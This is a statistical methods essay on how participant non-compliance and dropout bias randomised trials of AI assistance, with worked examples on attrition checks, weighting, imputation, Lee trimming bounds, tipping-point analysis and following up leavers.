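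The study's main estimate is that Copilot increased pull requests among adopters by 26.1%, with a standard error of 10.3 (a 95% confidence interval of roughly 6% to 46%). To get this precision, Cui and colleagues used a longer period, gave more weight to times when the arms differed most in adoption, and added a third company, which gave 3,054 developers access at staggered dates. They caution that the effect could differ if everyone adopted Copilot. The people who respond to an email may be those with the most to gain, or less active developers who write little code and gain less. The study also counts people as adopters from their first use, even if they later stop, so 26.1% is the effect of taking up Copilot, not of using it continuously.

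An earlier Accenture trial lost participants and did not fully measure compliance. The company laid off 42% of the participating developers and abandoned the experiment. The layoffs affected both arms about equally, but the control arm's Copilot use was not recorded until October 2023, so the difference in use between the arms was unknown. Cui and colleagues assumed that no controls had used Copilot before then and estimated a 39% fall in pull requests, with a standard error of 37 percentage points. Including this trial lowers the combined estimate from 26.1% to 21.3%.

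### Control participants who use AI anyway

The main difficulty in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) was that some control participants used AI despite their assignment. Shen and Tamkin asked programmers to complete tasks with an unfamiliar Python library, with or without an AI assistant, and then gave everyone a quiz without AI. In a first pilot with 39 people, 35% of the no-AI group used AI. A second pilot with 107 people had stricter warnings, but about 25% of the no-AI group still used it. Shen and Tamkin could see participants copying the instructions and pasting in code, and some admitted to using AI.

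Participants also used AI on the quiz. The complier formula can't correct for this, because their scores no longer measure what they learned.

The recruitment platform didn't allow screen recording, so Shen and Tamkin moved to one that did. In two further pilots with 20 people each, they found no AI use in the control group or during the quiz. In the main study of 52 people, the AI group scored 4.15 points lower on a 27-point quiz. If 35% of the controls had used AI and scored like the AI group, the expected gap would have been about 2.7 points, which a study of this size probably couldn't have distinguished from zero.

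The recordings also showed that AI use varied within the AI group. Only 16 of the 25 people with usable recordings asked the assistant to write code. Seven asked only conceptual questions and averaged 65% on the quiz, while four who left all the coding to the assistant averaged 39%. Participants chose how to use the assistant, so the difference in scores may partly reflect existing differences between the people. Still, a yes-or-no measure of AI use would put both groups in the same category.

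Undeclared AI use among online participants varies widely by recruitment platform. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran a five-minute survey about drones and privacy in the summer of 2025. They flagged 8% of participants as likely AI users on Prolific, a platform aimed at academic researchers, and 83.7% on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. These participants had not been told to avoid AI, so the figures don't show how many would break a rule. Some of the Mechanical Turk participants may also not have been independent individuals, since 40.8% of participants there had closely related internet addresses. Xu and Malkin asked another 50 Prolific participants not to use AI and flagged none of them, but the groups were too small to show that the request made the difference.

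### What monitoring can miss

Researchers can try to prevent or measure non-compliance. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), a survey of researchers who collect data from people, warns that existing safeguards are often easy to get around.

Network blocks and restricted laptops, both suggested by Paskov and colleagues' interviewees, can stop casual chatbot use during a session. They don't cover participants' phones, or what participants do at home between sessions of a weeks-long trial. AI is also built into ordinary tools, so blocking chatbot sites would not remove the AI overviews in web searches. *ChatGPT: Friend or Foe When Comprehending and Changing Unfamiliar Code* (2026), a coding experiment with ten participants in its final analysis, barred its no-AI group from using these overviews.

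Technical restrictions can also make participants' answers worse. When Xu and Malkin disabled copying and pasting on Mechanical Turk, at least 27.5% of participants still appeared to use AI, and 29.4% gave irrelevant or one-word answers.

Logging gives a good record of how the AI arm uses its assigned chatbot, but not of how participants use their own accounts. For controls, researchers must infer AI use from behaviour such as pasting in long passages, which misses people who retype a chatbot's answer or read it on another device. Completion time is little help, since Xu and Malkin's suspected AI users took longer than the others (a median of 10 minutes compared with 6). AI agents that operate a web browser are a newer problem. In tests in February 2026, Anthropic's Claude agent filled in the survey without producing any paste or typing events, although text that appears without typing is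 itself a clue.

Screen recording provides stronger evidence of whether participants follow their assignment, as Shen and Tamkin's pilots show, but it misses anything they do on a phone, and someone has to watch the recordings. People who object to being recorded may not enroll. If they learn of the recording only after assignment, they may quit, and controls who had planned to use AI anyway have the most reason to quit.

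**Exit surveys** are cheap to run, and some of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees recommend an "amnesty" that lets participants admit to breaking the rules without penalty. But participants may not believe the promise. Xu and Malkin told participants that their answers wouldn't affect their pay, and all 150 people recruited on Prolific denied using AI, including five whose copying and pasting suggested they had used it. Performance bonuses may make cheating more likely, although they also make participants' motivation more realistic.

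Controls' admissions of AI use are more useful for estimating how many used it than for deciding whom to exclude. The share who admit it is probably a lower limit on the share who used it. If 10% of controls admit to using AI but 30% actually did, the 7-point difference implies a complier effect of 14 points, not 10. Researchers who can't determine the true share could report the estimated effect across that range.

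## Can baseline data reveal and repair the bias?

Researchers can't see how participants who left would have done, but they often have baseline data on them from before the trial, such as their age, education, test scores and experience with AI. These data can show whether dropout has made the arms different, and researchers can sometimes use them to adjust the results. Neither helps if the reasons for leaving were never recorded.

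### The usual checks

Papers that check for attrition bias usually ask one or more of these questions:

- Did one arm lose a larger share of its people than the other?
- Did leavers have different baseline traits from stayers?
- Do the stayers in the two arms have similar baseline traits?

Equal dropout rates are weak evidence against bias, although dropout rates get the most attention. In the first section's example, 20 weak novices (20% succeed) left the control arm and 20 able ones (60% succeed) left the AI arm. As a result, an AI with no effect appeared to lower success by 10 points.

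| | Control arm | AI arm |
|---|---|---|
| Able novices who stay | 50 of 50 | 30 of 50 |
| Weak novices who stay | 30 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
| Successes among stayers | 30 + 6 = 36 of 80 (45%) | 18 + 10 = 28 of 80 (35%) |

Comparing dropout rates doesn't reveal the bias, because both are 20%. Comparing leavers with stayers doesn't reveal it either if the researcher pools the two arms, since half of the 40 leavers and half of the 160 stayers are able. Only comparing stayers across the arms reveals it. Able novices make up 62.5% of the remaining control arm and 37.5% of the remaining AI arm, a gap that chance would rarely produce (p = 0.002).

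Zhou and Fishbach (2016) showed in *The Pitfall of Experimenting on the Web* that dropout can create false findings in real online experiments. Attrition in the standard psychology tasks they ran online was between 30% and 50%. In one experiment, imagining putting on eyeliner appeared to make people lose weight. Men were more likely to quit when asked to imagine this, so the people who remained were more often women, who weigh less on average. Counting the men and women left in each arm would have revealed the mistake. In another experiment, explaining one's views on gun rights appeared to make people less favourable to guns. This finding was also false, but it sounds reasonable, so a researcher would have had less reason to check for dropout.

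Balance checks can also miss bias in a small trial. In the first section's example, where the control arm lost 30 weak novices and the AI arm lost 10, weak novices made up 29% of those who stayed in the control arm and 44% of those who stayed in the AI arm. With 100 people per arm, that difference is just statistically significant (p = 0.04). With 50 per arm and the same proportions leaving, it isn't (p = 0.14), although the bias is still 6 points.

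### Comparing four groups instead of two

Ghanem and colleagues worked out which comparisons researchers should make. Their tests use the outcome itself, measured before treatment, in four groups, the stayers and leavers of each arm. The right test depends on whose treatment effect researchers want to estimate.

For the effect on people who stay, the test is whether stayers have the same baseline outcomes in both arms, and whether leavers do too. Leavers may differ from stayers. For the effect on everyone enrolled, all four groups should have the same baseline outcomes.

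Ghanem and colleagues illustrate the tests with Progresa, a Mexican programme that paid poor families if they sent their children to school and visited health centres. Its evaluation randomised 506 localities. The follow-up surveys lost 18% of the children and 16% of the adults.

| Before the programme | Stayers, treated | Stayers, control | Leavers, treated | Leavers, control | p, effect on stayers | p, effect on everyone |
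|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children enrolled in school | 87.8% | 87.4% | 61.5% | 60.5% | 0.84 | below 0.001 |
| Adults in paid work | 46.3% | 46.8% | 47.2% | 48.6% | 0.70 | 0.13 |

Children who were missing from later surveys were much less likely to have been in school at the start, and this gap was equally large in both arms. The programme's estimated 4.6-point gain in enrolment is therefore credible for the children who stayed in the surveys, but not for all children. For adult employment, the tests give no reason to doubt that the estimated 1.4-point gain applies to all adults.

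The test should include leavers because randomisation made the arms alike before anyone left. If both arms lose the same share of people, any imbalance among the stayers has an opposite imbalance among the leavers. In the equal-rates example, the share of able novices differs between arms by 25 points among stayers and by 100 points in the opposite direction among leavers, because all of the AI arm's leavers are able and none of the control arm's are.

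A result can pass the tests and still be biased. The tests depend on the assumption that whatever affects the final outcome also affected the baseline one, so they can't detect a cause of dropout that first arises during the trial, such as a contaminated cell culture. Many uplift studies also lack a useful baseline outcome. If the outcome is completing a laboratory procedure that no novice has tried, everyone starts at zero. Ghanem and colleagues suggest choosing in advance a few traits that influence the outcome or share its causes, and testing those. For a laboratory trial, short tests of manual skill and scientific reasoning might work.

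They also explain when equal dropout rates would be reassuring. Some people stay only if they get the treatment, and others stay only if they don't:

dropout in control arm − dropout in AI arm = share who stay only with AI − share who stay only without AI.

In the equal-rates example both shares are 20%, so they cancel. If AI could keep people in a trial but never drive anyone out, equal rates would mean that nobody stayed or left because of their arm, and the stayers would be comparable across arms. David Lee's trimming bounds also assume that assignment affects whether people stay in only one direction.

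That assumption can fail in ordinary settings. Ghanem and colleagues give the example of a remedial mathematics programme in public schools. Struggling pupils might drop out of school without it, while the parents of strong pupils might move them to private schools because the programme makes classes larger. A chatbot could similarly encourage some participants to stay in a study and bore others into leaving.

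### What researchers do in practice

Ghanem and colleagues reviewed 96 field experiments published in economics journals between 2009 and 2015. Average attrition was 15%. Among the 77 experiments that lost at least 1% of their participants, 79% compared dropout rates and 61% tested whether baseline traits were balanced across the arms. 29% compared only dropout rates, a check that would have missed the 10-point error above, and 10% did neither test. Most of the balance tests (68%) covered only the participants who stayed.

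About three quarters of the experiments with balance tests checked traits one at a time, 17 of them on average, and none of these corrected for the number of tests. With 17 unrelated traits and no real imbalance, the chance of at least one "significant" difference is 58%. This makes false alarms common and gives authors an easy excuse to dismiss a real imbalance.

High attrition did not always cause detectable bias. Ghanem and colleagues applied their two tests to four published experiments with especially high attrition, and about two thirds of the outcomes passed both. The rest failed only the test for everyone enrolled. Results differed between outcomes within the same experiment, so a single attrition check for a whole study isn't enough.

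### Limits from education research

The What Works Clearinghouse, a US Department of Education initiative that rates studies of teaching programmes, sets numerical limits on attrition. The more people a trial loses overall, the smaller the difference it may have between arms. These are some of the limits in the What Works Clearinghouse's *Standards Handbook, Version 4.0* (2017):

| Share of participants lost | Largest difference, cautious limit | Largest difference, optimistic limit |
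|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6.3 points | 10.9 points |
| 20% | 5.4 points | 10.0 points |
| 30% | 4.1 points | 8.2 points |
| 40% | 2.6 points | 6.0 points |
| 50% | 1.0 point | 3.7 points |
| 60% | No difference is small enough | 1.4 points |

The limits are meant to keep the expected bias below 0.05 standard deviations, or about 2.5 percentage points for a task with a 40% success rate.

Reviewers choose the cautious limit when the treatment could affect who leaves, as with programmes outside school hours. According to the What Works Clearinghouse's later handbook, they should also use it when they can't defend either choice. AI trials would usually need the cautious limit, because participants know which arm they are in and can quit at any time. The choice of limit often determines whether a trial's attrition is acceptable. In an example from the What Works Clearinghouse's *Attrition Standard*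 (2015), a trial loses 10 of 50 people from one arm and 5 of 50 from the other. Its 15% overall attrition and 10-point difference between arms are too much under the cautious limit but acceptable under the optimistic one.

A trial that exceeds the attrition limit can still earn a rating, though a lower one, if its remaining participants had similar baseline traits across groups. Differences of up to 0.05 standard deviations are acceptable, differences between 0.05 and 0.25 require statistical adjustment, and larger differences fail.

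The limits depend on a model of how attrition relates to test scores, with assumptions chosen to fit several education trials. They don't protect against bias when that relationship differs between arms. In the equal-rates example, both arms lose 20% of their participants, so the study passes even the cautious limit, although its bias is four times the tolerated amount. Because it passes, reviewers would not have to check its baseline balance, even though it would fail that check badly.

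### An AI tutor trial with nearly equal exclusions

Chung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, randomised 1,047 students from ten high schools in Taipei taking a five-month programming course. Both arms had the same chatbot tutor. In the treatment arm an algorithm chose each student's practice problems, while the control arm followed a fixed sequence. On a final written exam without AI, the treatment arm scored 0.156 standard deviations higher.

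Chung and colleagues call their analysis intention-to-treat, but it covers only 770 of the 1,047 students. It leaves out 140 of the 524 in the control arm (26.7%) and 137 of the 523 in the treatment arm (26.2%). They found no significant difference between these rates (p = 0.85) and concluded that this eased concerns about bias. Similar rates ease those concerns only if the two arms also lost similar kinds of students.

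The exclusions also combine very different cases. Ninety-four students had no exam result, 29 were flagged for cheating in the exam, all in one classroom where the supervision instructions had been misunderstood, and 154 were final-year students whose course began before the algorithm was ready. A student's school year doesn't depend on the trial, so leaving out the final year keeps the arms comparable. But when those students are included, the effect falls to 0.116 standard deviations and is no longer significant at the 5% level. Chung and colleagues added this exclusion to those they had preregistered.

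About 175 of the students who signed up (16.7%) were in their final year, so about 100 of the excluded students came from the younger years. Randomisation should have split the final-year students about evenly between the arms, which implies that each arm lost roughly 50 younger students. That is about 12% attrition with little difference between arms, well within the cautious limit.

Two baseline traits look different between the arms among the 770 students. In the control arm, 32.0% said their main reason for taking the course was to learn skills for the AI era, compared with 43.5% in the treatment arm. Doctorates were reported for the parents of 9.4% of control students and 4.1% of treated students. The p-values are 0.013 for motivation and 0.012 for parents' education, or 0.130 for each after correction for the number of traits tested. The gap in motivation could inflate the result, because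 more motivated students might have done better in the exam under either sequence.

The published data can't directly show whether the motivation gap existed at randomisation. The balance table covers only the students in the final analysis, and they answered the "baseline" survey after the introductory module, when the treatment might already have influenced their answers. But dropout is an unlikely cause of the gap, and a chance difference at randomisation or an effect of the introductory module seems much more likely. The final analysis includes 123 control students and 168 treated students with this motive. If the arms began equal and each lost about 50 younger students, the control arm would have had to lose about 45 more students with this motive than the treated arm did, for instance 47 of 50 compared with 2 of 50.

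The two imbalances probably matter little for the result. Adjusting for motivation, parents' education, prior skill, school and other traits gives an effect of 0.150 standard deviations among the 716 students with complete surveys.

### Weighting the people who stay

When baseline data do show a problem, researchers can try to repair it. *Inverse probability weighting* lets each stayer stand in for similar people who left. The researcher first estimates each person's probability of staying from their arm and recorded traits, then calculates

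weight = 1 ÷ probability of staying

estimated mean = sum of (weight × outcome) ÷ sum of weights,

using only the stayers in both sums. Suppose one arm has four novices, and one of the two weak ones leaves.

| Novice | Aptitude | Probability of staying | Weight | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Able | 1 | 1 | 8 |
| B | Able | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| C | Weak | 1/2 | 2 | 3 |
| D | Weak | 1/2 | – | Missing |

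The unweighted average for the participants who stayed is 17 ÷ 3 = 5.7. Counting C twice to stand in for D gives a weighted average of (8 + 6 + 2 × 3) ÷ 4 = 5, which is the full arm's average if D would have scored 3, like C. If D would have scored 1, the full arm's average would be 4.5, so the weighted average would still be too high.

Weighting can remove the false harm in the equal-rates example, but only if the researcher estimates the probability of staying separately for each arm. In the control arm, 30 of 50 weak novices stayed, so each gets a weight of 5/3, and their 6 successes count as 10. In the AI arm, the 30 able novices who stayed get the same weight, and their 18 successes count as 30. The success rate is then 40% in both arms. If the researcher pools the arms, able and weak novices both have an 80% chance of staying, so everyone gets the same weight and the 10-point error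 remains.

Song objects that weighting estimates the effect only for people whose outcomes researchers observed. That doesn't seem right for these weights, which in the example recover the result for all 100 people in each arm if the missing-at-random assumption holds.

Weighting also works only if some people of every kind stay, an assumption known as overlap. If all 50 weak novices in a study leave, weighting cannot represent them. If one stays, her result counts 50 times, so the estimate depends heavily on how she happened to perform.

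### Filling in missing results

*Multiple imputation* fills in the missing outcomes instead. It usually has these steps:

1. Use the stayers to build a model that predicts outcomes from arm and recorded traits.
2. Give each leaver a random outcome drawn from the model's predictions.
3. Repeat this to make, say, 20 completed datasets.
4. Estimate the effect of AI in each one and average the 20 estimates.

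In the first section's control arm, 34 of the 70 stayers succeeded and 30 weak novices left. The model would give each leaver about a 20% chance of success. One dataset might add 5 successes and another 8, giving success rates of 39% and 42%. Their average is near the true 40%.

Random draws are better than a single best guess, because a guess treats invented outcomes as if they were real and makes the result look too precise. The final margin of error includes the disagreement between datasets:

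total variance = average variance within datasets + (1 + 1/number of datasets) × variance between datasets.

If the usual standard error is 7 points and the 20 estimates have a standard deviation of 3 points, the combined standard error is √(49 + 1.05 × 9), or about 7.6 points.

The imputation model has to suit the data. Song points out that Amelia II, a common imputation program, assumes that the variables jointly follow a normal distribution, which poorly describes outcomes such as whether someone finished a task. Imputation also doesn't lower a trial's attrition rate. The What Works Clearinghouse still counts a participant with an imputed outcome as lost.

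*Full-information maximum likelihood* reaches a similar result without filling anything in. It looks for the averages and correlations that make all the recorded data most probable. A stayer contributes both a baseline and a final score to this calculation, while a leaver contributes only a baseline score. In the simplest case, with one baseline score and normally distributed results, the estimate for an arm is

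final mean = stayers' final mean + slope × (everyone's baseline mean − stayers' baseline mean),

where the slope is how much the final score rises with each baseline point. Suppose stayers averaged 60 on an aptitude test and 40 on the final test, everyone averaged 50 on the aptitude test, and the slope is 0.5. The estimated final mean for the whole arm is 40 + 0.5 × (50 − 60) = 35.

This approach suits trials that measure people repeatedly, because someone who leaves in week 5 still contributes four weeks of data. Zhao and colleagues used it in their trial of giving up ChatGPT.

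### Conformal prediction intervals

Song proposes a newer method based on *conformal inference*, which puts a margin of error around the predictions of any model, including a machine-learning model. The researcher trains the model on some of the stayers and compares its predictions for other stayers with their known outcomes. If 95% of those predictions are within 12 points of the actual outcome, the margin for a new, similar person is about 12 points either way.

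Leavers might be younger or less skilled than stayers, so the method has to correct for differences in recorded traits before it applies the margin to leavers. It must also predict each leaver's outcome with and without the treatment to get an interval for the effect on that person. Researchers can then average the individual effects to compare stayers, leavers and everyone enrolled. In Song's simulations, the intervals were narrower than those of existing methods and contained the true effect more reliably.

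Conformal intervals are attractive because they don't require outcomes to follow a particular distribution or the prediction model to be correct. Song criticises imputation for depending on strong assumptions about why data are missing, but the new method itself requires overlap and assumes that outcomes are missing at random. If the most frustrated people leave and nobody recorded frustration, a 95% interval may contain the truth much less than 95% of the time.

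### When recorded traits are enough

All of these repairs require outcomes to be missing at random, or nearly so. In AI trials, this is most plausible when people leave for reasons largely unrelated to the task, or when researchers recorded the main factors that affect both leaving and performance. A server failure during a ten-minute online experiment probably affects people of all abilities. In a school trial, past marks predict exam results well, and many absences come from timetable clashes. In a company trial, managers might move whole teams to other projects, and job records would show which teams.

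The assumption that baseline data account for dropout is much less believable when people quit because the task is going badly. In a cell-culture study, for example, an aptitude score from the first day doesn't show whose cells later died. Motivation causes the same problem, because people who care less about the study tend both to quit and to do worse, and few studies measure motivation well.

Suppose the weak novices who left the first section's trial would have succeeded only 10% of the time. Weak novices as a whole still have a 20% success rate, so those who stayed succeeded more than 20% of the time. The researchers know everyone's aptitude but not who was struggling.

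| | Control arm | AI arm | Apparent effect of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, if nobody had left | 40% | 40% | 0 points |
| Stayers, unadjusted | 37 of 70 (52.9%) | 39 of 90 (43.3%) | −9.5 points |
| Stayers, weighted by aptitude | 47.5% | 41.25% | −6.25 points |

Weighting removes only about a third of the bias. Imputation from the same aptitude scores would give about the same answer, so agreement between the two methods would not show that either is right. Adjustment can increase the total error if it removes one of two biases that were cancelling each other out.

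Researchers can make the assumption more plausible by recording progress, frustration and intention to continue throughout the trial, then using these records to estimate who was likely to leave or to impute final results. They shouldn't simply add these measures as controls when comparing the arms, because AI may have changed them. If a chatbot helps people partly by reducing frustration, comparing equally frustrated people would hide that benefit. Regular surveys can also miss what happens just before someone leaves. If a novice reports good progress, but her last cells die the next day and she never comes back, the data will still show her as doing well.

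## How far could the missing results change the answer?

Adjusting for baseline data can't correct for causes of dropout that nobody recorded. But researchers can work out how much the missing results could change the answer, without assuming that participants who dropped out resemble those who stayed.

Suppose 200 novices take a laboratory course, half of them with a chatbot, and some leave before the practical test at the end.

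| | AI arm | Control arm |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned | 100 | 100 |
| Took the test | 90 | 75 |
| Passed | 54 (60%) | 36 (48%) |
| Left before the test | 10 | 25 |

Among those who took the test, the AI arm's pass rate is 12 points higher. The effect for everyone enrolled depends on how many leavers would have passed in each arm:

effect in points = 18 + 10 × (pass rate of AI leavers) − 25 × (pass rate of control leavers).

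If every leaver counts as a failure, the arms have 54 and 36 passes, and the effect is 18 points. If leavers would have passed as often as the stayers in their arm, the first arm gains 6 passes and the second gains 12, so the effect falls to 12 points.

### Worst-case bounds

The most cautious approach is to recalculate the effect using the most extreme results the participants who left could have had. Lee (2008), in *Training, Wages, and Sample Selection*, credits Joel Horowitz and Charles Manski with a general framework for these *worst-case bounds* in experiments.

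| | AI leavers | Control leavers | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest effect | All 10 fail | All 25 pass | 54 − 61 = −7 points |
| Largest effect | All 10 pass | All 25 fail | 64 − 36 = +28 points |

The bounds are 35 points apart because, for any yes/no outcome, the width is the sum of the two arms' dropout rates (here 10% and 25%). If an arm loses 10% of its people, its pass rate is 10 points higher if they all pass than if they all fail, and the bounds on the difference between arms combine the ranges for both. For an outcome on a scale, the width is the same sum multiplied by the length of the scale. Balancing dropout between the arms would not narrow the bounds if the sum stayed the same. Dropout rates of 17% and 18% would also give a width of 35 points.

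*Combining Double Sampling and Bounds to Address Nonignorable Missing Outcomes* (Coppock, Gerber and colleagues, 2017) shows that a larger trial doesn't narrow these bounds either. With 1,000 people per arm and the same percentages, the difference between arms among participants who stayed would have a 95% confidence interval of about +7 to +17 points, which looks decisive. The worst-case bounds would still be −7 to +28, or about −11 to +32 after allowing for chance.

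Worst-case bounds are least informative when the outcome can vary widely. Lee studied the effect on wages of Job Corps, a US training programme for disadvantaged people aged 16 to 24. Four years after randomisation, 61% of the people offered the programme and 57% of the controls had a job, and the rest had no wage to compare. The worst-case bounds on the effect were −0.75 to +0.80 in the logarithm of wages, where 0.05 means about 5%, so they were almost as consistent with a huge loss as with a huge gain. An outcome with no upper limit, such as the hours someone needs to finish a task, has no finite worst-case bounds.

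### Trimming bounds

Lee's alternative, which some trials of AI at work and of AI's effects on beliefs or well-being now report, adds an assumption about why the arms kept different numbers of people. Suppose the chatbot can persuade people to stay but never drives anyone out. Everyone who took the test in the control arm would then also have taken it with a chatbot. Because of randomisation, the AI arm should contain about 75 people of the same kind, plus 15 who stayed only because they had AI. The share to remove from the AI arm's stayers is

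(0.90 − 0.75) ÷ 0.90 = 1/6, or 15 of 90 people.

Nobody knows which 15 they are, so the researcher tries both extremes.

| Who the extra 15 were | AI arm after trimming | Control arm | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| All passed | 39 of 75 (52%) | 36 of 75 (48%) | +4 points |
| All failed | 54 of 75 (72%) | 36 of 75 (48%) | +24 points |

The bounds no longer include zero, but they are also estimates. With 100 people per arm, the true difference in retention could plausibly be from 5 to 25 points, so the right number to trim is uncertain. A trial this small could not rule out a zero effect even with no dropout.

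Trimming doesn't require the outcome to have a minimum and maximum, so it also works for wages and completion times. In the Job Corps data, Lee trimmed 6.8% of the employed people in the programme group and got bounds of −0.019 to +0.093, one fourteenth as wide as the worst-case bounds.

These bounds describe only the people who would take the test whichever arm they were in, here 75 of every 100 enrolled. Lee shows that the data can't reveal the effect on anyone else under these assumptions. Another 15 would take the test only if they had AI, so they never produce a control result, and the remaining 10 wouldn't take it in either arm. A university deciding whether to buy chatbots would want to know the effect on those 15, who may gain the most. AI could also add more than 24 points for a determined novice.

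### When AI keeps some people and drives out others

Trimming bounds can be wrong if assignment makes some people more likely to stay and others more likely to drop out, as when a chatbot encourages some novices and bores others. In Zhao and colleagues' trial, the larger bonus probably kept some people in the two-week arm, but others may have left because they didn't want to go without ChatGPT for that long.

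Even a few such people can widen the bounds a lot. Suppose 5 of every 100 novices would take the test only if they did *not* have AI. Then only 70 would take it with or without AI, and the researcher has to trim 20 people from the AI arm and 5 from the control arm. This widens the bounds from +4 and +24 points to −3 and +33 points. *Robustify and Tighten the Lee Bounds* (2023) develops a method for cases where researchers are willing to assume that only a small share of people break the rule.

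Researchers can also drop the assumption. Of every 100 people, at most 25 would leave the control arm and at most 10 would leave the AI arm, so at least 65 would stay in both. Trimming each arm to 65 people in the most extreme ways gives bounds of −11 to +43 points. These are wider than the worst-case bounds because they describe a smaller group, and less is known about its members. Lee notes that this version is informative only if the two retention rates total more than 100%.

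Under the one-direction assumption, if both arms keep the same share of participants, there is nobody to trim and the bounds shrink to a single number. In the previous section's equal-rates example, where the arms lost different kinds of novices, that number would be −10 points, although the true effect was zero. Lee suggests a partial check, which is to compare the baseline traits of the stayers in the two arms. These should be similar if retention is equal and the assumption holds. In the example they differ, so the check would have revealed the error.

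In week 90 of the Job Corps study, the two groups had similar employment rates, and Lee's bounds on the wage effect were only 4.2% to 4.3%. Much of that precision came from assuming that the programme pushed everyone's employment in the same direction. *Generalized Lee Bounds* (Semenova, 2020) found that it did not. Between weeks 60 and 89, the programme lowered employment on average but raised it in some groups, including applicants who had recently received welfare payments. When Semenova used 28 baseline traits to allow for effects in both directions, the week-90 bounds widened to −2.7% to +11.1%.

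### What baseline traits add

Recorded traits can make trimming bounds narrower and more credible. Suppose the novices in the invented trial took an aptitude test on the first day, and each arm began with 50 able and 50 weak people.

| | Control: took the test | Control: passed | AI: took the test | AI: passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Able | 45 | 30 | 45 | 42 |
| Weak | 30 | 6 | 45 | 12 |

All 15 extra people in the AI arm are now known to be weak novices. Only 12 weak novices in that arm passed, so at least 3 of the 15 failed. In the worst case, trimming removes 12 passes and 3 failures, leaving 42 passes among 75 people (56%). The lower bound rises from +4 to +8 points, while the upper bound stays at +24.

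Semenova's generalisation also lets the chatbot's effect on dropout differ in direction between groups. If the chatbot bored able novices into quitting but encouraged weak ones to stay, the researcher would trim able people from the control arm and weak people from the AI arm. The assumption that the effect runs in one direction then has to hold only among people with the same recorded traits, which is more believable but still impossible to prove. *Robustify and Tighten the Lee Bounds* warns that this assumption may still be too strong if the traits don't predict much.

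With many traits, the bounds can become very narrow. Semenova had 5,177 traits for the Job Corps applicants. Under the assumption that only a few of these affected employment and wages, the week-90 bounds narrowed to 4.0–4.6%, with a 95% confidence region of 0.1% to 7.8%. Without that assumption, the data could not exclude a zero effect. *Generalizing Trimming Bounds for Endogenously Missing Outcome Data Using Random Forests* instead finds useful traits with a machine-learning method that averages many decision trees. But the Job Corps analysis had 9,145 people, and an uplift study with 153 participants couldn't reliably learn from thousands of traits. It could use a good aptitude test and perhaps one or two others.

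### How different would the leavers have to be?

A *tipping-point analysis* finds what outcomes the leavers would need to have had to overturn the result. In the invented trial, the effect is zero when 25 times the pass rate of leavers in the control group equals 18 plus 10 times the pass rate of leavers in the AI group.

| AI leavers who would have passed | Control leavers who would have to pass for the effect to vanish |
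|---|---|
| 0% | 72% |
| 30% | 84% |
| 60% | 96% |
| More than 70% | More than 100%, which is impossible |

Suppose AI leavers would have passed at the same 60% rate as AI stayers. For the control arm to match that rate, 24 of its 25 leavers would have had to pass, although only 48% of its stayers did. That would be surprising if people left because they were struggling, but less so if the control arm's best novices left for laboratory jobs. Exit interviews and baseline scores can help researchers judge which explanation is more likely.

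The threshold for losing statistical significance is lower. With 1,000 people per arm, the result would stop being significant if about 80% or more of the people who left the control arm would have passed.

*Delta-adjusted imputation* is a way to do this analysis with multiple imputation:

1. Impute the missing results as if they were missing at random.
2. Make the imputed results better or worse by a chosen amount, called delta.
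3. Estimate the effect again, including its margin of error.
4. Repeat with larger deltas until the conclusion changes.

With no baseline data, imputation gives each participant who left the control arm a 48% chance of passing. Each 10 points added to that chance lowers the estimated effect by 2.5 points, because a quarter of the arm is missing. The effect reaches zero when the added amount, called delta, is 48 points. If the researcher had recorded aptitude, delta would measure how much leavers differ from stayers of the same aptitude, and a large delta would be harder to believe.

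Researchers should vary delta separately in each arm. If they add the same 40 points to both, all the AI leavers and 88% of the control leavers pass, yet the effect is still +6 points. A common delta makes the result look impossible to overturn because it leaves out the most important case, in which different kinds of people left each arm.

### A tipping value that was off the scale

*Learning to GUIDE the Group* (Liu, Kuo and colleagues, 2026), which tested AI moderators for group discussions, shows how much a tipping point depends on the assumption about the other group. In the first study, 432 people, in groups of three, used a moderator with instructions written by experts. In the second, another 462 people used one whose rules an AI had derived largely from the earlier conversations. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how much the moderator made their discussion more productive, and the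 average was 3.96 in the first study and 3.66 in the second.

Liu and colleagues tested whether missing ratings could explain the lower score by giving every missing rating in both studies the maximum of 5. The second study still scored lower, at 3.99 compared with 4.15. To close the gap, its missing ratings would have had to average 5.65, which is impossible on a five-point scale. The required averages for two other ratings, satisfaction and comfort with the moderator, were also above 5, at 5.31 and 5.09.

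The tipping value of 5.65 assumes that the first study's missing ratings were also 5s. If they instead matched that study's observed average, the tipping value would be about 4.9, which is possible only if nearly everyone missing from the second study would have given top marks. In the worst case, with 1s for the first study's missing ratings and 5s for the second's, the second study would have the higher average. The published averages also imply that about 18% of ratings were missing in the first study and 25% in the second, which is hard to reconcile with Liu and colleagues' statement that retention was, if anything, higher in the second.

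A bigger limitation is that participants weren't randomised between the two studies being compared. Those in the second study expected less of AI moderators before they began, and adjusting for this reduces the gap in the productivity rating from 0.30 to about 0.21. A tipping-point analysis covers only missing results, so even if the missing ratings would have to take impossible values to change the result, the analysis can't show that the new rules caused the lower ratings.

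### Following up a sample of leavers

Researchers can also collect some of the missing results. If contacting everyone who left would cost too much, they can contact a random sample to represent the rest. The sample has to be random because the leavers who are easiest to reach may differ from the others.

In the invented trial, suppose the researchers invite all 10 people who left the AI group, and a random 10 of the 25 who left the control group, to take the test for extra pay. Of the 10 invited from each group, 8 come and 4 pass. Each person invited from the control group represents 2.5 people who left it, so the 4 passes count as 10 and the 2 people who didn't come count as 5. The researchers now need worst-case bounds only for those who still didn't take the test.

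| | Known passes | Estimated passes from follow-up | Still unknown | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI arm | 54 | 4 | 2 | 58% to 60% |
| Control arm | 36 | 10 | 5 | 46% to 51% |

The bounds on the effect are now +7 to +14 points, a width of 7 points instead of 35. The small sample adds uncertainty due to chance, so with only 25 people who left the control group, it would be better to invite them all. Sampling saves more effort in a large trial.

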